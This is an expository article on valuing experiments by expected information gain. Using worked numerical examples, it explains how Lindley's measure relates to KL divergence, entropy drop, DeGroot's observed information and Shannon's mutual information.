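# Valuing an experiment by the expected shift in the investigator's beliefs, and its link to mutual information

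## What does it mean to value an experiment by what it teaches?

The expected information gain of an experiment is how far an investigator expects its result to shift her beliefs. She computes it before running the experiment, from what she already believes and a model of how the data arise. She can use it to choose between experiments when she doesn't expect a practical benefit from any of them. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956, using mathematics from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The measure equals what information theorists call mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

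An astronomer who suspects that a star has a planet can measure the star's position again next week or wait three months. She wants whichever measurement will teach her more about the orbit, since neither will earn her anything. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) list similar questions in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field: where to place a sensor, whether a noisier measurement would do, and how much data to collect. The astronomer has to rank the two dates before she has data from either, so she can compare them only by the range of results she thinks each might give.

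### How a result changes a belief

The unknown fact is called the state, X. The investigator's belief about X is a set of probabilities, one for each value X might take, that add up to one. If three theories compete, for example, she might give them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Statisticians call her belief before the experiment her prior and her belief after it her posterior.

In the simplest case, a hypothesis is either true or false. Suppose an investigator thinks it is 70% likely to be true, and can run a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. These probabilities and the matching ones for a negative result make up the likelihood, which is the probability of each outcome given each possible state. Multiplying each one by her prior probability for that state gives the probability of every combination of state and outcome.

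| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis true | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Hypothesis false | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is her predictive distribution, the probabilities she gives to the outcomes before she sees one. It depends on her prior belief in the hypothesis as well as on the test. A colleague who gave the hypothesis a probability of only 20% would give a positive result on the same test a probability of 0.32.

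Once the result is in, she keeps the column that happened, throws away the other, and rescales what is left so that it adds up to one. That is all Bayes' rule amounts to here. In symbols, with P for the prior, Q for the posterior and y for the outcome she saw:

Q(x) = P(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

A positive result raises her probability to 0.56 / 0.62, or 90.3%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.14 / 0.38, or 36.8%. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. She starts at 7 to 3 in favour, and a positive result multiplies those odds by four while a negative result divides them by four, because each outcome is four times as likely under one state as under the other.

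### Expecting to move without knowing which way

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probability she gives to reaching each, is 0.62 × 90.3% + 0.38 × 36.8% = 70%, which is her prior. The average equals the prior whatever the numbers. When she multiplies Q(x) by p(y), the p(y) in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels and leaves P(x) × p(y | x). Summing over all outcomes then gives P(x), because the probabilities of the outcomes in any one state add up to one.

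An investigator who gives her hypothesis 70% and also expects the experiment to raise her confidence on average is contradicting herself. If she could foresee that the test would leave her at 75% on average, she would already have grounds for believing 75% and should move there without running the test. An outsider, however, can expect her confidence to change on average without contradicting himself. Someone who already knows that the hypothesis is true, for instance, expects her to end up at 79.6% on average, because he gives the positive result a probability of 0.8, while she gives it 0.62.

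A positive result raises her probability by 20.3 percentage points, and a negative one lowers it by 33.2. The drop is larger but less likely, and the two cancel on average. Ignoring direction, the expected size of the change is 25.2 points.

That figure depends on how much she has left to learn. If she had begun at 99%, a positive result from an equally accurate test would have taken her to 99.7% and a negative one to 96.1%, an average movement of about 1.2 points.

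*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) describes the general method, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the value of the shift in belief it would cause, then add up the products. The probabilities come from the predictive distribution. The hard part is valuing the shift, for which percentage points are a poor unit.

Suppose the investigator could run a different test instead, one that never comes out positive when the hypothesis is false but misses half the time when it is true. With probability 0.35 she gets a positive result and becomes certain. With probability 0.65 she gets a negative result and her belief falls to 53.8%. The average movement is 21 points, so the first test scores clearly higher by this measure. Yet the second test has a better than one-in-three chance of settling the question, which the first can never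 do. Counting percentage points gives no extra weight to getting close to certainty. Going from 50% to 51% barely reduces her doubt, while going from 98% to 99% halves it, but each counts as one point. On the logarithmic scale that Lindley adopted, the two tests score almost the same.

### Bits, surprisal and entropy

The logarithms come from engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) needed a unit to measure how much information a telegraph line or radio link could carry. A relay is a switch with two positions, so two relays have four joint positions, three have eight, and each extra relay doubles the number. Engineers want a measure by which three relays store three times as much information as one, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions provides it. Shannon called the unit a bit, a word he took from J. W. Tukey. With natural logarithms, the unit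 is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The same logarithm can measure surprise: the surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability someone gave it beforehand. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. When two events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add. In the running example, the investigator's surprisal is 0.69 bits if the test is positive and 1.40 bits if it is negative.

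An experiment should be valued by how much she can expect to learn about the state from its data, not by how much the data will surprise her. An outcome can surprise her without teaching her anything about the state. The result of a fair coin toss always carries 1 bit of surprisal, more than a positive result on her test, but it has no bearing on her hypothesis.

Entropy, the other quantity she needs, is average surprisal. For a set of probabilities p,

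H = −Σ p log₂ p

and it measures how uncertain she is before she learns the answer. At 70% she would have a surprisal of 0.51 bits on learning that the hypothesis is true and 1.74 bits on learning that it is false; weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.88 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the most that a question with two answers can hold. At 99% to 1% the entropy is down to 0.08 bits. Four equally likely theories give 2 bits. As Shannon points out, entropy is zero only when one possibility has all the probability, and for a fixed number of possibilities it is highest when they are all equally likely.

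### From telegraph lines to experiments

One of Shannon's examples is very close to an experiment. A transmitter sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one in a hundred. Shannon argues that the receiver gets less than 990 bits of information a second, even though 990 digits arrive intact, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. He then considers noise so strong that the received digits have nothing to do with the transmitted ones. Half of them would still match by chance, so counting matches would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

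His solution is to look at what the receiver believes. Before a digit arrives, she gives zero and one equal probability, an entropy of 1 bit. After she receives a zero, she is 99% sure that the transmitter sent a zero, and her entropy is 0.081 bits. The line has removed 0.919 bits of uncertainty per digit, or 919 bits a second. When the noise is at its maximum, her probabilities stay at 50%, and the measure correctly gives a rate of zero.

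The same account describes what an experiment teaches if the transmitted digit stands for a fact about nature and the received digit for a measurement. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) write in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that Lindley treated the unknown parameter as Shannon's source and the sample of data as the noisy channel. According to *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), an overview of the subject, he was the first to use information theory to quantify what an experiment contributes in a Bayesian analysis.

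Shannon's probabilities describe a source whose statistics the engineer can study, such as how often English uses the letter E. The analogy is weaker for a hypothesis about a particular planet, which is either true or false, with no frequency to study, so the 70% describes the investigator's belief. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, accepted this and made the prior part of the measure. As a result, two competent people can put different values on the same experiment, as the investigator at 70% and the one at 99% do.

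Statisticians already had ways to plan experiments without such a measure. Huan and colleagues trace the older tradition to agricultural trials in the early twentieth century, where a good design made a hypothesis test as sensitive as possible. A second tradition, which developed around the same time as Lindley's paper, started from decisions. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, recount its standard example, from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. A buyer inspects a sample from a lot of manufactured goods, then accepts or rejects the lot. The inspection is worth whatever it saves her in bad purchases. This approach works well when there is such a decision to make.

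Often an experiment isn't meant to inform a decision. Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "to gain knowledge about the world." The astronomer Thomas Loredo thinks this is normal in the physical sciences. He observes in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that the costs and benefits of a decision are obvious in econometrics or biometrics, whereas a physicist usually wants only to report what the data imply for the various hypotheses. She has no payoff to put into the calculation, but she does have a prior and a likelihood, which are all that Lindley's measure needs.

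Even an investigator with a practical purpose may struggle to quantify its value. Manathunga and colleagues, who work on blood surveys that track an epidemic, note that people can't always say in advance how the information will improve health. Unlike Lindley, they choose the cheapest sample that will probably give an estimate of the infection rate to within a set margin, because experts find such a margin easier to state than a utility. So a lack of clear payoffs is a reason to look for some measure of learning, but not by itself a reason to choose Lindley's.

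Lindley's proposal went mostly unused for decades. To apply it, an investigator must compute a posterior for every possible result and then average over all of them. Loredo notes that Lindley's paper already recognised this computational obstacle. Faster computers have since made the calculation feasible for many realistic models.

Kevin Gross, a statistician, and Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, use the idea to explain why scientists pick the questions they do, rather than to improve experiments, given that grant panels judge a project before anyone knows the result and journals judge it afterwards. They assume that scientists value a study by how far it shifts beliefs, their own or their colleagues'. They count growing confidence in the leading theory as a shift too, so the investigator who goes from 70% to 90.3% has learned something, even though her test came out the way she thought it probably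 would.

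## How should the value of one observed outcome be measured?

Once the result is in, the investigator can ask how much it has taught her. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of her posterior from her prior, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. With P for the prior and Q for the posterior, her belief shift is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

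The sum has one term for each state x. The ratio Q(x) / P(x) is the factor by which the result changed that state's probability. Its logarithm is positive if the state became more probable and negative if it became less so. The sum weights each logarithm by Q(x), the probability she now assigns to the state.

A positive test result raises the investigator's probability that her hypothesis is true from 0.7 to 0.903, a factor of 1.29, and multiplies her probability that it is false by 0.32. The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 0.368 and −1.632. Weighted by the updated probabilities, they become 0.332 and −0.158, which add up to a value of 0.174 bits. For a negative result, the weighted terms are −0.341 and 0.678, which add up to 0.337 bits. The total is zero if a result leaves all her probabilities unchanged, and positive otherwise.

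### An improvement in her forecast

Gross and Bergstrom explain the value of an outcome by treating the investigator's belief as a forecast of the state. If she later learned the true state, she could score her forecast by its surprisal, where lower is better. The outcome's value is how much she thinks it has improved her forecast.

After the positive result, if her hypothesis is true, her old forecast scores 0.515 bits and her new one 0.147, an improvement of 0.368. If it is false, her score worsens by 1.632, from 1.737 to 3.369. These two changes are the logarithms in the formula. She doesn't know which case she is in, so she averages them using her new probabilities and gets an expected improvement of 0.174 bits. Averaging the improvement under other scoring rules gives other divergences.

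She averages using her posterior because it reflects the result as well as everything her prior reflected. If she used her prior, any result that changed her beliefs would seem to make her forecast worse, because someone who believes 70% expects the best score from a forecast of 70%. For example, weighted by her prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the positive result makes her forecast 0.232 bits worse.

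Without its minus sign, 0.232 is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, D(P‖Q). The swapped value for the negative result is 0.326 bits. Some researchers use this order. In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) defines an observer's surprise as the divergence of prior from posterior, averaged over the prior, and says the asymmetry usually does not matter. According to *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction*, a later version that Baldi developed with Itti puts the posterior first.

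The order matters most when a result settles the question. The alternative test that never comes out positive when the hypothesis is false can take her from 70% to certainty. With the posterior first, that change is worth log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515 bits, which is the surprisal of the hypothesis under her prior. With the prior first, it is worth infinitely many bits, because the formula divides by a posterior probability of zero. Any result that ruled out any hypothesis, however far-fetched, would then have infinite value. In *Finding useful questions*, which compares ways to value a question, Nelson (2005) notes the same problem with a measure called diagnosticity and doubts that anyone values an answer infinitely.

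### Why not use surprisal?

It would be simpler to score the outcome by its surprisal, which in this example puts the two results in the same order as the KL divergence does. But at 0.69 and 1.40 bits both figures are much too large, and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* contains an identity that shows where the excess comes from:

surprisal of the outcome = belief shift + average of −log₂ p(y | x) under the posterior

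The last term is the surprisal the outcome would still have had, on average, if she had already known the state. Her test is wrong one time in five, so she could not have been sure of the result even if she had known whether the hypothesis was true. The positive result's 0.69 bits of surprisal consist of 0.17 bits of information about the hypothesis and 0.52 bits of noise. The negative result's 1.40 bits consist of 0.34 bits of information and 1.06 bits of noise.

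If a coin toss has no bearing on the investigator's hypothesis, all of its surprisal is noise. Even a relevant toss may teach her very little. In *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, Markant and Gureckis give the example of someone who believes that a coin is fair. She is as unsure as possible about how it will land, but neither heads nor tails is likely to convince her that it is biased.

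Baldi illustrates the difference between surprisal and belief change with the "snow" on an untuned television. By Shannon's measure, snow carries more information than any programme, because each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns of random dots. When the snow first appears, it shifts the viewer's beliefs, since it might mean a storm or a child playing with the controls. After a few seconds she expects snow, so new frames no longer change her beliefs, though each still has megabytes of surprisal.

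### Why not use the drop in entropy?

A more serious alternative comes from Shannon's treatment of the noisy telegraph line, which measures what the receiver learns by how much uncertainty the line removes. The equivalent for a single result is the entropy drop, the investigator's prior entropy minus her posterior entropy. Lindley defined the information from one outcome this way in 1956.

| Measure, in bits | Positive result | Negative result |
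| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence of posterior from prior | 0.174 | 0.337 |
| Entropy drop | 0.423 | −0.068 |
| Surprisal of the outcome | 0.690 | 1.396 |

The entropy drop ranks the two results in the opposite order. A positive result takes her from fairly sure to very sure, so her entropy falls by almost half. A negative result takes her from 70% on one side to 63% on the other, slightly closer to an even split, so her entropy rises. Baldi rejects the measure because of this change of sign. Nelson cites a similar objection from the psychologists Evans and Over, who in 1996 found it implausible that an answer that changes someone's beliefs could have negative usefulness.

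It would also be odd to give no credit for a reversal. If a result took her from 70% to 30%, she would now disbelieve what she used to believe, yet her entropy would not change. The KL divergence, by contrast, is 0.489 bits.

Measurements on a continuous scale bring out the difference more fully. Suppose an astronomer's best guess for a planet's mass is 10 Earth masses, with a standard deviation of 2, and her instrument's error also has a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are normal, her uncertainty shrinks to a standard deviation of 1.41 whatever the instrument reads. The entropy drop is therefore 0.5 bits for every possible reading. The KL divergence depends on the reading. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and a normal posterior with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², it is

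D(Q‖P) = ½ [ln(σ₀²/σ₁²) + σ₁²/σ₀² − 1 + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ₀²]

in nats. The last term grows with the square of the distance her best guess has moved. A reading of 10 confirms her guess and is worth 0.14 bits, while a reading of 16 moves her guess to 13 and is worth 1.76 bits. The entropy drop treats the two readings as equally instructive, since it looks only at the width of her uncertainty and ignores its location.

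On a continuous scale, the entropy drop also depends on how the investigator chooses to describe the unknown, a defect Lindley acknowledged. For example, a square plate's side could be any length up to 2 metres, with all lengths equally likely, and a gauge shows only whether the side is longer than 1 metre. Either reading rules out half the possible lengths and doubles the probability density of the rest, so the KL divergence is 1 bit. If she describes the plate by its side, the entropy drop is also 1 bit for either reading. If she describes it by its area, the entropy drop is 2 bits when the plate is small and zero when it is large, although she has learned the same thing. Gopalan (2015), in *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling*, proves that no such relabelling can alter the KL divergence. Changing the scale multiplies the prior and posterior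 densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

### DeGroot's argument about negative information

These examples suggest that the entropy drop is a flawed measure of what a result is worth. The statistician Morris DeGroot explained the flaw in 1984 in *Changes in Utility as Information*, which starts from a person who must make a decision whose payoff depends on the unknown state. He writes that the natural way to value a result is to subtract the payoff she expected before seeing it from the payoff she expects afterward, but this difference can be negative.

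Suppose the investigator will win $100 if she correctly guesses whether her hypothesis is true. Before the test, she would guess "true" and expect to win $70. After a negative result, she would guess "false" and expect to win only $63. DeGroot thinks she plainly should not regret seeing the result or ignore it. A result that leaves her less certain indicates that her prior may have been misleading, with most of its weight on the wrong answer, and this is as informative as a result that makes her more certain.

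His remedy is to change the comparison. Without the test she would have guessed "true," and by her present beliefs that guess is worth only $37. The result has let her switch to a guess worth $63, so its value is $26. The $70 no longer matters, because she now thinks it was an overestimate. In general, DeGroot defines the observed information in a result as

I(y) = (best expected payoff under Q) − (expected payoff under Q of the decision she would have made under P)

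This can never be negative, since she is free to stay with her old decision if it still looks best.

In this bet a positive result is worth nothing, because she would have guessed "true" anyway. To give credit for every change of belief, DeGroot considers a decision in which she announces a probability for each state and her payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her best choice is to announce what she believes. The gain from updating her announcement instead of repeating the old one equals the KL divergence.

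Applying the rejected comparison to the same payoff gives the entropy drop. Before the test, she expects a surprisal of 0.88 bits from her forecast. After a negative result, she expects 0.95 bits, which is 0.07 worse. But if she kept saying 70%, she would now expect 1.29 bits, so updating her forecast lowers her expected surprisal by 0.34 bits. The entropy drop compares her new prospects with what she expected before the test, while the KL divergence compares them with what she would face now if she ignored the data. The second comparison seems clearly right for the value of a result, because she could ignore the data but can't go back to when the world looked more predictable.

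Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, agrees and makes non-negativity part of the definition of observed information. Without it, he argues, a person would seem worse off for finding out that her assumptions were misguided. He says a sample that raises her expected loss may be "a highly informative warning." An unusually large belief shift may mean that the data were exceptionally informative, but it may also mean that her model of the experiment was wrong or, most likely in his view, that her prior was in the wrong place. DeGroot adds that she can't tell from a single observation whether the prior or the model is wrong.

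### What the entropy drop is good for

The entropy drop correctly measures how much more certain she is than she was, which she sometimes needs to know. If she plans to keep testing until she is 95% sure one way or the other, a negative result at the start has left her further from stopping, and only the entropy drop reflects this. Ginebra treats the uncertainty in a belief as a separate concept from the information in an observation. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they measure how much a single stimulus or response conveys, and *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* concludes that no one definition is right for every purpose.

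Unlike the KL divergence, the entropy drop is also additive over a series of results. Suppose she runs her test twice and gets a negative result, then a positive one. Her odds fall by a factor of four and then rise by the same factor, so she is back at 70%. The entropy drops are −0.068 and 0.068 bits, which sum to zero. The KL divergences are 0.337 and 0.326 bits, which sum to 0.663, although she ends with the belief she started with. Nelson mentions the intuition that two pieces of data that cancel out in this way were useless.

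DeGroot deals with this through what he calls retrospective information, where she values each earlier step by the beliefs she holds at the end. Once she is back at 70%, she judges that the negative result made her forecast worse by 0.326 bits and the positive result improved it by the same amount, so the sum is zero, as it should be. But the negative result, which she valued at 0.337 bits when she saw it, now has a negative value. I think the 0.337 bits should be read as her estimate of the improvement, based on what she knew then, which later evidence can overturn.

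Choosing between the KL divergence and the entropy drop doesn't affect which experiment she should run, because their averages are equal for every experiment. Here both average 0.236 bits when weighted by her probabilities for the two results. Nelson therefore treats them as equivalent for choosing questions, while noting that they give particular answers different values. The swapped divergence averages 0.268 bits, so it also gives the experiment as a whole a different value.

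### How reports of "negative information" arise

Different fields use the same words for these quantities, so people are repeatedly puzzled about whether information can be negative. Gureckis describes his own confusion in *A Note About Negative Information*. A colleague, Mike Frank, had asked on Twitter whether the information gain from each new example must shrink steadily as a learner sees more of them. Gureckis replied that information gain could not be negative, then realised that he was contradicting his own work. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018) defines the information gain of an answer as the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy, which is negative whenever the answer leaves the learner less sure. Fred Callaway soon produced simulations in which information gain was negative.

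Both claims were correct, because they used "information gain" to mean different things. In information theory, it usually means mutual information, which is an average over all outcomes and cannot be negative. In psychology, it often means the drop in entropy for one outcome, which can be negative. Gureckis points out that Lindley had already explained how this happens, since a surprising value may leave us less sure of the unknown than we were before the experiment.

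Terms vary even among people who study single outcomes. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) calls the entropy drop "response-specific information", while *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* applies "information gain" to a KL divergence. "Surprise" can mean either the surprisal of the data or, in Baldi's sense, a shift in belief. The meaning of a negative figure therefore depends on the formula used. If the figure is an entropy drop, the investigator became less certain, though she may well have become more accurate.

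In neuroscience, *stimulus-specific information* is the entropy drop averaged over the responses that one stimulus tends to evoke. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* reports that it can be negative for a rare stimulus. Weak evidence of a rare stimulus shifts probability away from the common ones, which raises entropy even though the stimulus actually present becomes more probable. The same happens to the investigator if her hypothesis is false. A negative result raises her probability that it is false from 30% to 63%, but the entropy drop is −0.068 bits.

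Another source of confusion, according to Gureckis, is that the average entropy drop is sure to be non-negative only if the learner weights the outcomes by her own predictive distribution. In Callaway's simulations, the prior was so inaccurate that every data point was surprising at first, and the entropy drop could then be negative even when averaged over many samples.

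## Why does the expected belief shift equal mutual information?

A positive result would shift the investigator's belief by 0.174 bits, and a negative one by 0.337 bits. Before the test, she doesn't know which result she will get, so she can at best average the two shifts, weighting each by the probability she gives to that result: 0.62 × 0.174 + 0.38 × 0.337 = 0.236 bits. This average is the expected information gain. It equals the mutual information of the state and the outcome, a quantity that Shannon analysed in 1948 and Robert Fano later named. The proof is short and needs only the rule for multiplying probabilities.

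### The derivation

Each possible outcome y has its own posterior, so it is clearer to write the posterior as p(x | y) than as Q(x). The prior is p(x) and the predictive probability of the outcome is p(y). The expected information gain is then

Σ_y p(y) Σ_x p(x | y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)]

The inner sum is the KL divergence for one outcome, and the outer sum averages it over outcomes. Since p(y) is the same for every x, it can move inside the inner sum, where p(y) × p(x | y) is the probability of that state and that outcome occurring together, p(x, y). The two sums merge into one, with a term for each combination of state and outcome:

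Σ_{x,y} p(x, y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)]

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(y) gives

Σ_{x,y} p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

which is the definition of the mutual information I(X; Y).

The last line is itself a KL divergence. It compares the probabilities she gives to the combinations with the ones she would give if she thought the outcome had no bearing on the state. To get these, she multiplies the overall probability of the state by that of the outcome. For her test, the calculation has four rows:

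| State and result | Her probability | Probability if unrelated | log₂ of the ratio | Weighted by her probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, positive | 0.56 | 0.434 | 0.368 | 0.206 |
| True, negative | 0.14 | 0.266 | −0.926 | −0.130 |
| False, positive | 0.06 | 0.186 | −1.632 | −0.098 |
| False, negative | 0.24 | 0.114 | 1.074 | 0.258 |

The last column adds up to 0.236 bits, as it should.

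The final formula treats the state and the outcome alike, so on average she learns as much about the state from the outcome as she would about the outcome from the state. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an inferential reading, in which she sees the data and learns about the state, from a predictive one, in which she learns the state and can better forecast the data. In the predictive reading, learning that the hypothesis is true would raise her probability for a positive result from 62% to 80%, a shift of 0.109 bits. Learning that it is false would lower that probability to 20%, a shift of 0.533 bits. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these shifts also average 0.236 bits.

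The same two numbers are the reductions in her surprisal for the true state that an onlooker would expect from the test if he already knew the truth and agreed with her likelihood. He would expect a reduction of 0.109 bits if the hypothesis is true and 0.533 bits if it is false. Both are positive, so he would expect the test to improve her forecast in either case, although an unlucky result could still make it worse.

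### The same number from entropies

Splitting the logarithm of p(x | y) / p(x) into two parts gives the expected entropy drop. The average of −log₂ p(x | y) is the uncertainty she expects to have left once she has seen the outcome, which information theorists call the conditional entropy, H(X | Y). The average of −log₂ p(x) is her prior entropy, H(X). So

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

She starts with 0.881 bits of uncertainty. A positive result would leave her with 0.459 bits and a negative one with 0.949. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average is 0.645 bits, so the expected reduction in her uncertainty is 0.881 − 0.645 = 0.236 bits.

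The KL divergence and the entropy drop rank her two results in opposite orders but agree on average. Both subtract the posterior's entropy from an average of the prior surprisals −log₂ p(x), but the KL divergence weights those surprisals by the posterior and the entropy drop weights them by the prior. Since the average of her possible posteriors is her prior, the difference disappears when she averages over outcomes. The KL divergence is 0.248 bits lower than the entropy drop for a positive result and 0.405 bits higher for a negative one. Weighted by the results' probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38, these differences cancel up to rounding.

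Bayes' rule gives another form. It says that p(x | y) / p(x) equals p(y | x) / p(y), so she can replace one fraction with the other inside the logarithm, a substitution that *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) makes in the last line of its derivation. The result is a difference between two entropies of the outcome:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

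The first term, H(Y), is her uncertainty about the result, which is 0.958 bits for probabilities of 62% and 38%. The second, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty she would still have about the result if she knew the state. Her test is wrong one time in five whether or not the hypothesis is true, so this is the entropy of an 80–20 split, or 0.722 bits. The difference is again 0.236 bits. This form also follows from the earlier identity that divides an outcome's surprisal into belief shift and noise. Averaging each term over the outcomes gives H(Y) = I(X; Y) + H(Y | X).

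It is often the easiest form to use, because she can apply it without working out a posterior for each result.

### Mutual information between which two things?

This quantity is only loosely the mutual information between her beliefs and the data. Mutual information relates two uncertain quantities, and she already knows that her prior is 70%. Her posterior is uncertain before the test, but its mutual information with the data is a different number. Each result leads to a different posterior, so anyone who knew the posterior could work out the result. Their mutual information is therefore the whole entropy of the outcome, 0.958 bits, about three quarters of which is noise.

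The two variables are the state and the outcome. Her beliefs enter the formula as the probabilities of those variables, because the joint distribution p(x, y) is her prior multiplied by her likelihood. The 0.236 bits therefore depend on her beliefs as well as the test. An identical test has an expected information gain of 0.182 bits for the colleague who starts at 20%, and 0.012 bits for someone at 99%. Banerjee (2025) writes in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, "The prior is part of the experiment." Different priors leave different amounts of uncertainty for the data to resolve, so a figure in bits means little without the prior.

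An engineer who wants to value the apparatus alone can find the prior that maximizes the mutual information. For this test, that prior is an even split, which gives 0.278 bits. Shannon called this maximum the channel's capacity, and here it is the most that anyone who accepts the test's error rates can expect to learn from one run.

### Never negative, whatever the labels

The expected information gain is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative if none of them is. The proof uses the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1 and equals it only at t = 1. If t is the ratio of prior to posterior, then in nats

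−D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)] ≤ Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] ≤ 0

where the sums run over the states to which the posterior gives some probability. The last step holds because the posterior adds up to one over those states and the prior to at most one. The divergence is zero only if the prior and posterior agree everywhere. For the average to be zero, every outcome that could occur must leave her belief where it was, which means that the state and the outcome are independent.

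Independence is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. Suppose a machined part is equally likely to be one notch too small, exactly right or one notch too large, and a gauge shows only the size of the error. A reading of one notch is equally likely to come from a part that is too small or too large, so the correlation between the reading and the signed error is zero. But the machinist still learns from the reading whether the part is right, which is worth 0.918 bits.

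Relabelling the state doesn't change any KL divergence, so it doesn't change the mutual information or the average entropy drop either, though it can change the drop for a single outcome. When the investigator described the square plate by its area, the drop was 2 bits for one reading and zero for the other. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 1 bit, the same as when the plate is described by its side. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that one-to-one changes to the outcome make no difference either, so it doesn't matter whether a thermometer reads in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

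### Adding up a series of experiments

If she runs two experiments, their results Y₁ and Y₂ together form one larger outcome. The change in her belief from start to finish is the product of two changes:

p(x | y₁, y₂) / p(x) = [p(x | y₁) / p(x)] × [p(x | y₁, y₂) / p(x | y₁)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over everything that might happen gives the chain rule:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

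The last term is the expected gain from the second experiment after she has updated on the first, averaged over the first experiment's possible results. The chain rule holds for averages, but the KL divergences for a single sequence of results need not add up. A negative result followed by a positive one gave shifts totalling 0.663 bits, yet returned her to her original beliefs. DeGroot proves that other measures of information also add up on average.

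Running her test twice is worth 0.398 bits, of which the first run contributes 0.236 and the second 0.162. The 0.162 is an average over the two possible first results. If the first run is positive, she is at 90.3% and expects only 0.102 bits from a repeat. If it is negative, she is at 36.8%, close to an even split, and expects 0.260 bits, more than she expected from the first run. Mike Frank asked whether the information gain from each new example must shrink steadily. The gain can grow along a particular sequence of results, but its average over all sequences can't, provided that the examples are of the same kind and independent once the state is known, as her two runs are. This is because seeing the first result can only reduce, on average, her uncertainty about the second, while the noise in the second stays the same.

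Without that proviso, a second experiment can be worth more than it would have been alone. In a blinded trial of a drug against a placebo, the analyst may learn that group A did better than group B before learning which group took the drug. If a coin toss assigned the labels, neither this result nor the key to the labels alone gives any information about whether the drug works better than the placebo, but together they can settle the question. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the trial is free of error, the first step is worth zero bits and the second is worth 1 bit, whichever order the analyst takes them in.

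The chain rule also assumes that she updates her beliefs about everything she is unsure of. If she doesn't know exactly how often her test goes wrong, she learns from the first run about both the test and the hypothesis, and she needs both to predict the second run. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) warn that an experimenter who updates only the quantity of interest ignores information she already has. They add that updating all the parameters ensures the expected gains at each step add up to the total.

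### Summaries and limits

An investigator can't make her data more informative by processing them. Let S be any summary that she computes from the outcome Y, with or without some added randomness. Having both S and Y tells her no more about the state than having Y, so the chain rule gives

I(X; Y) = I(X; S) + I(X; Y | S)

and the last term can't be negative. The summary is therefore worth at most as much as the full data. If she runs her test twice and records only the number of positive results, she loses nothing, because the order makes no difference to her posterior. Statisticians call a summary of this kind sufficient. If she records only whether both runs were positive, her 0.398 bits fall to 0.263. The inequality also underlies David Blackwell's way of ranking experiments, in which one experiment is at least as good as another if adding noise to its data can reproduce the other's.

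Ebrahimi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts. An investigator often cares about the state only because it helps her predict the next observation. When observations are independent given the state, a sample can affect her prediction only by changing her beliefs about the state, so it can't be worth more for the prediction than for the state, and it is usually worth much less. One run of her test gives her 0.236 bits about the hypothesis but only 0.074 bits about the result of the next run, because that result is mostly noise that no amount of past data could remove.

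The expected gain also has two upper limits. When the state has a finite list of possible values, its entropy can't be negative, so I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is at most H(X), meaning she can't expect to remove more uncertainty than she has. For her hypothesis that limit is 0.881 bits, which only an error-free test would reach. By the same argument, a finite list of possible results limits the gain to H(Y). *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent predictive uncertainty, notes in a derivation that the entropy of an outcome with K possible values is at most log K. A yes-or-no result is therefore worth at most 1 bit in expectation, and a player needs at least twenty yes-or-no questions to be certain of identifying one of a million equally likely objects.

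The shift from a single result can exceed the limit. If a hypothesis has a probability of one in a thousand and a flawless test confirms it, the shift is almost 10 bits. But that result is so unlikely that the expected shift from the test is only 0.011 bits.

For a continuous quantity such as a length, the prior sets no such limit, since a perfect instrument would pick out one value from infinitely many. The outcome still sets a limit, so a gauge with 256 possible readings can't be worth more than 8 bits, however little noise it has.

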